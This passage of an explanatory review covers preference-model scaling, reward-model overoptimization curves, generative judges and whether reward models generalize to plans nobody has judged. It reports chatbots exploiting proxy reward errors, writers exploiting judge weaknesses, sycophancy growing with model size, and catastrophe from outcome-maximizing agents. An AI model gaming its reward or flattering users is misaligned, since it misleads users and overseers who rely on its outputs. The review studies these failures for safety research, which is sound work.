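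Models trained on these mathematics pairs did no better than guessing on other subjects, whereas models trained on votes from mathematics forums transferred well. The labels may explain the difference, since the pairs contrast right solutions with wrong ones, while forum votes also reflect clarity and relevance. The amounts of data and the base models differed too, so this is only a plausible explanation.

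### Predicting people's opinions and behaviour

A stand-in for human judgment should also predict the responses of people who disagree with one another. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested this on answers to the World Values Survey, choices in psychology experiments, and a long-running American study that follows the same people for decades. They used 85 small models from the suite Held and colleagues built to study relative scaling laws. Loss fell steadily with more computation on all three tasks. Computation explained 85% of the variation in loss on the World Values Survey, 97% on the psychology experiments and 88% on the long-running study.

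The benefit varied by country. Among 35 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, general benchmark scores explained 60% of the variation in how well models predicted Canadian opinion, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. The link was stronger for places that pretraining text mentions more often (correlation 0.7), much as computation helped most with the English of countries that had many speakers online.

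Larger models were no better at matching people's aversion to risk, or the way people use what they learn in one task to guess rewards in a related one. It was also difficult to match individual quirks and how people forget an old task while learning a new one. Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on the experiments to see whether better training data would help. The larger models still had no significant advantage on four of the five hardest tasks. On the fifth, where people differ in how much they value future rewards, larger models did improve after fine-tuning, so the earlier weakness there probably came from missing data.

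Whether a model should share these traits depends on its purpose. A model that simulates survey respondents should be as averse to risk as real people are. A model that approves plans on people's behalf may not need every human bias, but if it misjudges their aversion to risk, it could approve gambles they would refuse.

Forecasts from these trends need care. Ziems and colleagues estimate that 83 times as much computation could bring the error for Myanmar close to zero. The same straight line predicts a negative error at 100 times the computation, but their measure cannot be negative, so the trend must bend. For the long-running American study, they estimate that five more points of accuracy would take over 1,000 times the computation, and that accuracy has a ceiling of about 77%.

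### Why optimization is a different kind of shift

Training a chatbot to earn high rewards favors responses that the preference model scores highly, whether because they are good or because the model overrates them. The training therefore selects partly for the preference model's errors. This differs from testing a film-review classifier on toaster reviews, which are unfamiliar to the classifier but were not chosen because it overrates them.

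Suppose a response's reward is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors average zero over random responses, but among responses with a reward of 3, the average quality is 1.5 and the average error is also 1.5. A test on random responses can't reveal this overestimate, even if the responses come from a new source.

In this simple case, searching harder still improves quality, though only half as fast as it raises the reward. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the search moves away from the training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the range that people compared, and a preference model may learn that longer is always better. A chatbot trained against it will then produce answers far longer than anyone wants. This is a failure of OOD robustness under a shift that the chatbot's own training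 creates.

### The overoptimization curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect without collecting huge numbers of human judgments. They used a preference model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to supply the "gold" rewards, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimized a chatbot against each proxy and recorded how the gold reward changed. They measured the chatbot's distance from the original model as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the two models' responses.

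They optimized either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n responses and the proxy picks one. The gold reward rose and then fell in both cases:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

α governs the early gains and β the later decline. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at a distance of 2.5 with a gain of 1.25, and the whole gain is gone at a distance of 5. Halving β doubles all three numbers. A distance of 2.5 corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses, and a distance of 5 to choosing the best of about 200 billion.

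As the proxy preference models grew, β fell smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their size. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed. Larger preference models could therefore withstand more optimization, which Gao and colleagues interpreted as greater robustness. They also found weak evidence that preference models with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size. That would resemble the pattern in classification, where a larger model often does better on shifted data only because it is better at the task.

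The size of the chatbot mattered less. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, though two sizes are too few to establish a rule. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the preference model. All these models are small and old. Another model supplied the gold rewards, so the experiment leaves out the difference between what people choose and what they want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of curve for methods with no separate preference model, and finds that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length.

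More comparisons help too, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the true gain:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Even with p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million raises the part of the limit that comes from the data by only 8%. Curves of this shape fitted well in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

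### Judges that write their verdicts

Many newer preference models are generative, meaning they write out a verdict instead of producing a number. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained generative judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to compare short stories. "Thinking" judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and "answer-only" judges gave just the verdict. They then used each judge to train a writer model by having the judge repeatedly choose between two of the writer's new stories. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes served as the gold reference.

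The thinking judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human stories at every size. But the gold reference rated the writers trained by answer-only judges higher in seven of eight matched settings. The average lead was 126 Elo points, enough to win about 67% of comparisons. (Elo ratings use the Bradley-Terry formula with a different unit.) In one test, a judge that was 79.2% accurate trained a stronger writer than a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate. Accuracy on the human stories therefore did not predict which judge would work best on the stories that training produced.

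Writers also declined after their peak, by an average of 60 points with answer-only judges and 130 with thinking ones. When trained by a thinking judge, the 8-billion-parameter writer peaked at about step 130, sooner than the 4-billion one, which peaked at about step 320. This differs from what Gao and colleagues found for two sizes of chatbot. Perhaps more capable writers find a judge's weaknesses faster.

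Larger judges mostly helped. With a 4-billion-parameter writer, the peak rating was 1,488 using an answer-only judge of the same size, 1,549 using an 8-billion-parameter judge, and 1,719 using a 14-billion-parameter judge. Among thinking judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter model.

The gold reference is a limitation of all these results. It is an answer-only model from the same family as the judges, so it may favor the same stories as the answer-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the answer-only story in 42, which is no clear advantage. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only writer at its peak opened with the same line. Most readers would presumably object to that, but the gold reference still rated the writer highly.

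### Outcomes that nobody has judged

Proposals for approval-directed agents need a preference model to judge plans unlike any that people have evaluated. The first reason to expect this to work is the record on natural shifts. Many shifts that badly hurt older models have only mild effects on broadly pretrained ones. Models trained on forum votes learned to spot flaws in chatbot responses, and they improved with more data. Larger preference models have also tended to withstand more optimization. If people judge strange outcomes by familiar considerations, such as suffering or consent, a model that has learned those considerations might apply them correctly to a plan nobody has seen.

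One objection is that the gains from scale aren't consistent. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collected earlier results and found that whether scale helps depends on the risk. Larger models were often more sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear) but better at estimating how likely they were to be right. Most of these comparisons covered only two to five model sizes. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger models exploited flawed rewards less but still did so. WorldPM's flat results on subjective preferences and falling scores on harmlessness also support the objection, and they concern the kind of judgment most relevant here.

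Broad training data is also a limited reason to expect robustness, because it may help by including examples similar to the test cases, as it largely did for CLIP on drawings. No dataset can include outcomes that have never occurred, though it may include their parts.

The conditions for a reliable trend are also doubtful, because optimization selects the cases where the preference model errs, and nobody has the correct labels needed to check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls it an open problem, even for ordinary tasks, to certify that an evaluator stays accurate once a model has optimized against it, because success on a fixed benchmark does not guarantee that accuracy.

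Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy formalise this worry in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). Their agent knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. They assume the present state of the world is far better than what an agent would bring about by maximising an unrelated reward. Under these conditions, maximising the reward leads to catastrophe unless the reward contains an enormous amount of information about what people really want. An incompetent agent is harmless in this model, because reaching an extreme outcome takes skill. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

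How far this applies to real systems depends partly on how much information they have. Each comparison adds at most one bit, so even 15 million votes provide little by this standard. Pretraining text also contains much about what people value, but nobody knows whether a model's reward captures enough of it. Unlike the optimists, Aouad and colleagues assume that a comparison reveals nothing about responses that nobody compared. The transfer from mathematics votes to general chat shows that real preference models can generalize beyond the compared responses, though only among responses people can judge.

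The theorem also covers only agents rewarded for outcomes. An approval-directed agent earns approval for its actions, which might keep it closer to what people understand. However, much of the problem returns if the overseer approves actions because of their predicted outcomes. There is also much less reason to build an agent that takes only actions people already understand.

Researchers can run partial tests by training a model on cases that non-experts can judge and checking it on harder cases that experts can judge. These tests can't cover cases that are too hard for the experts. Canale reviews related work, including a finding that oversight succeeds less often as the overseer falls further behind the system in capability.
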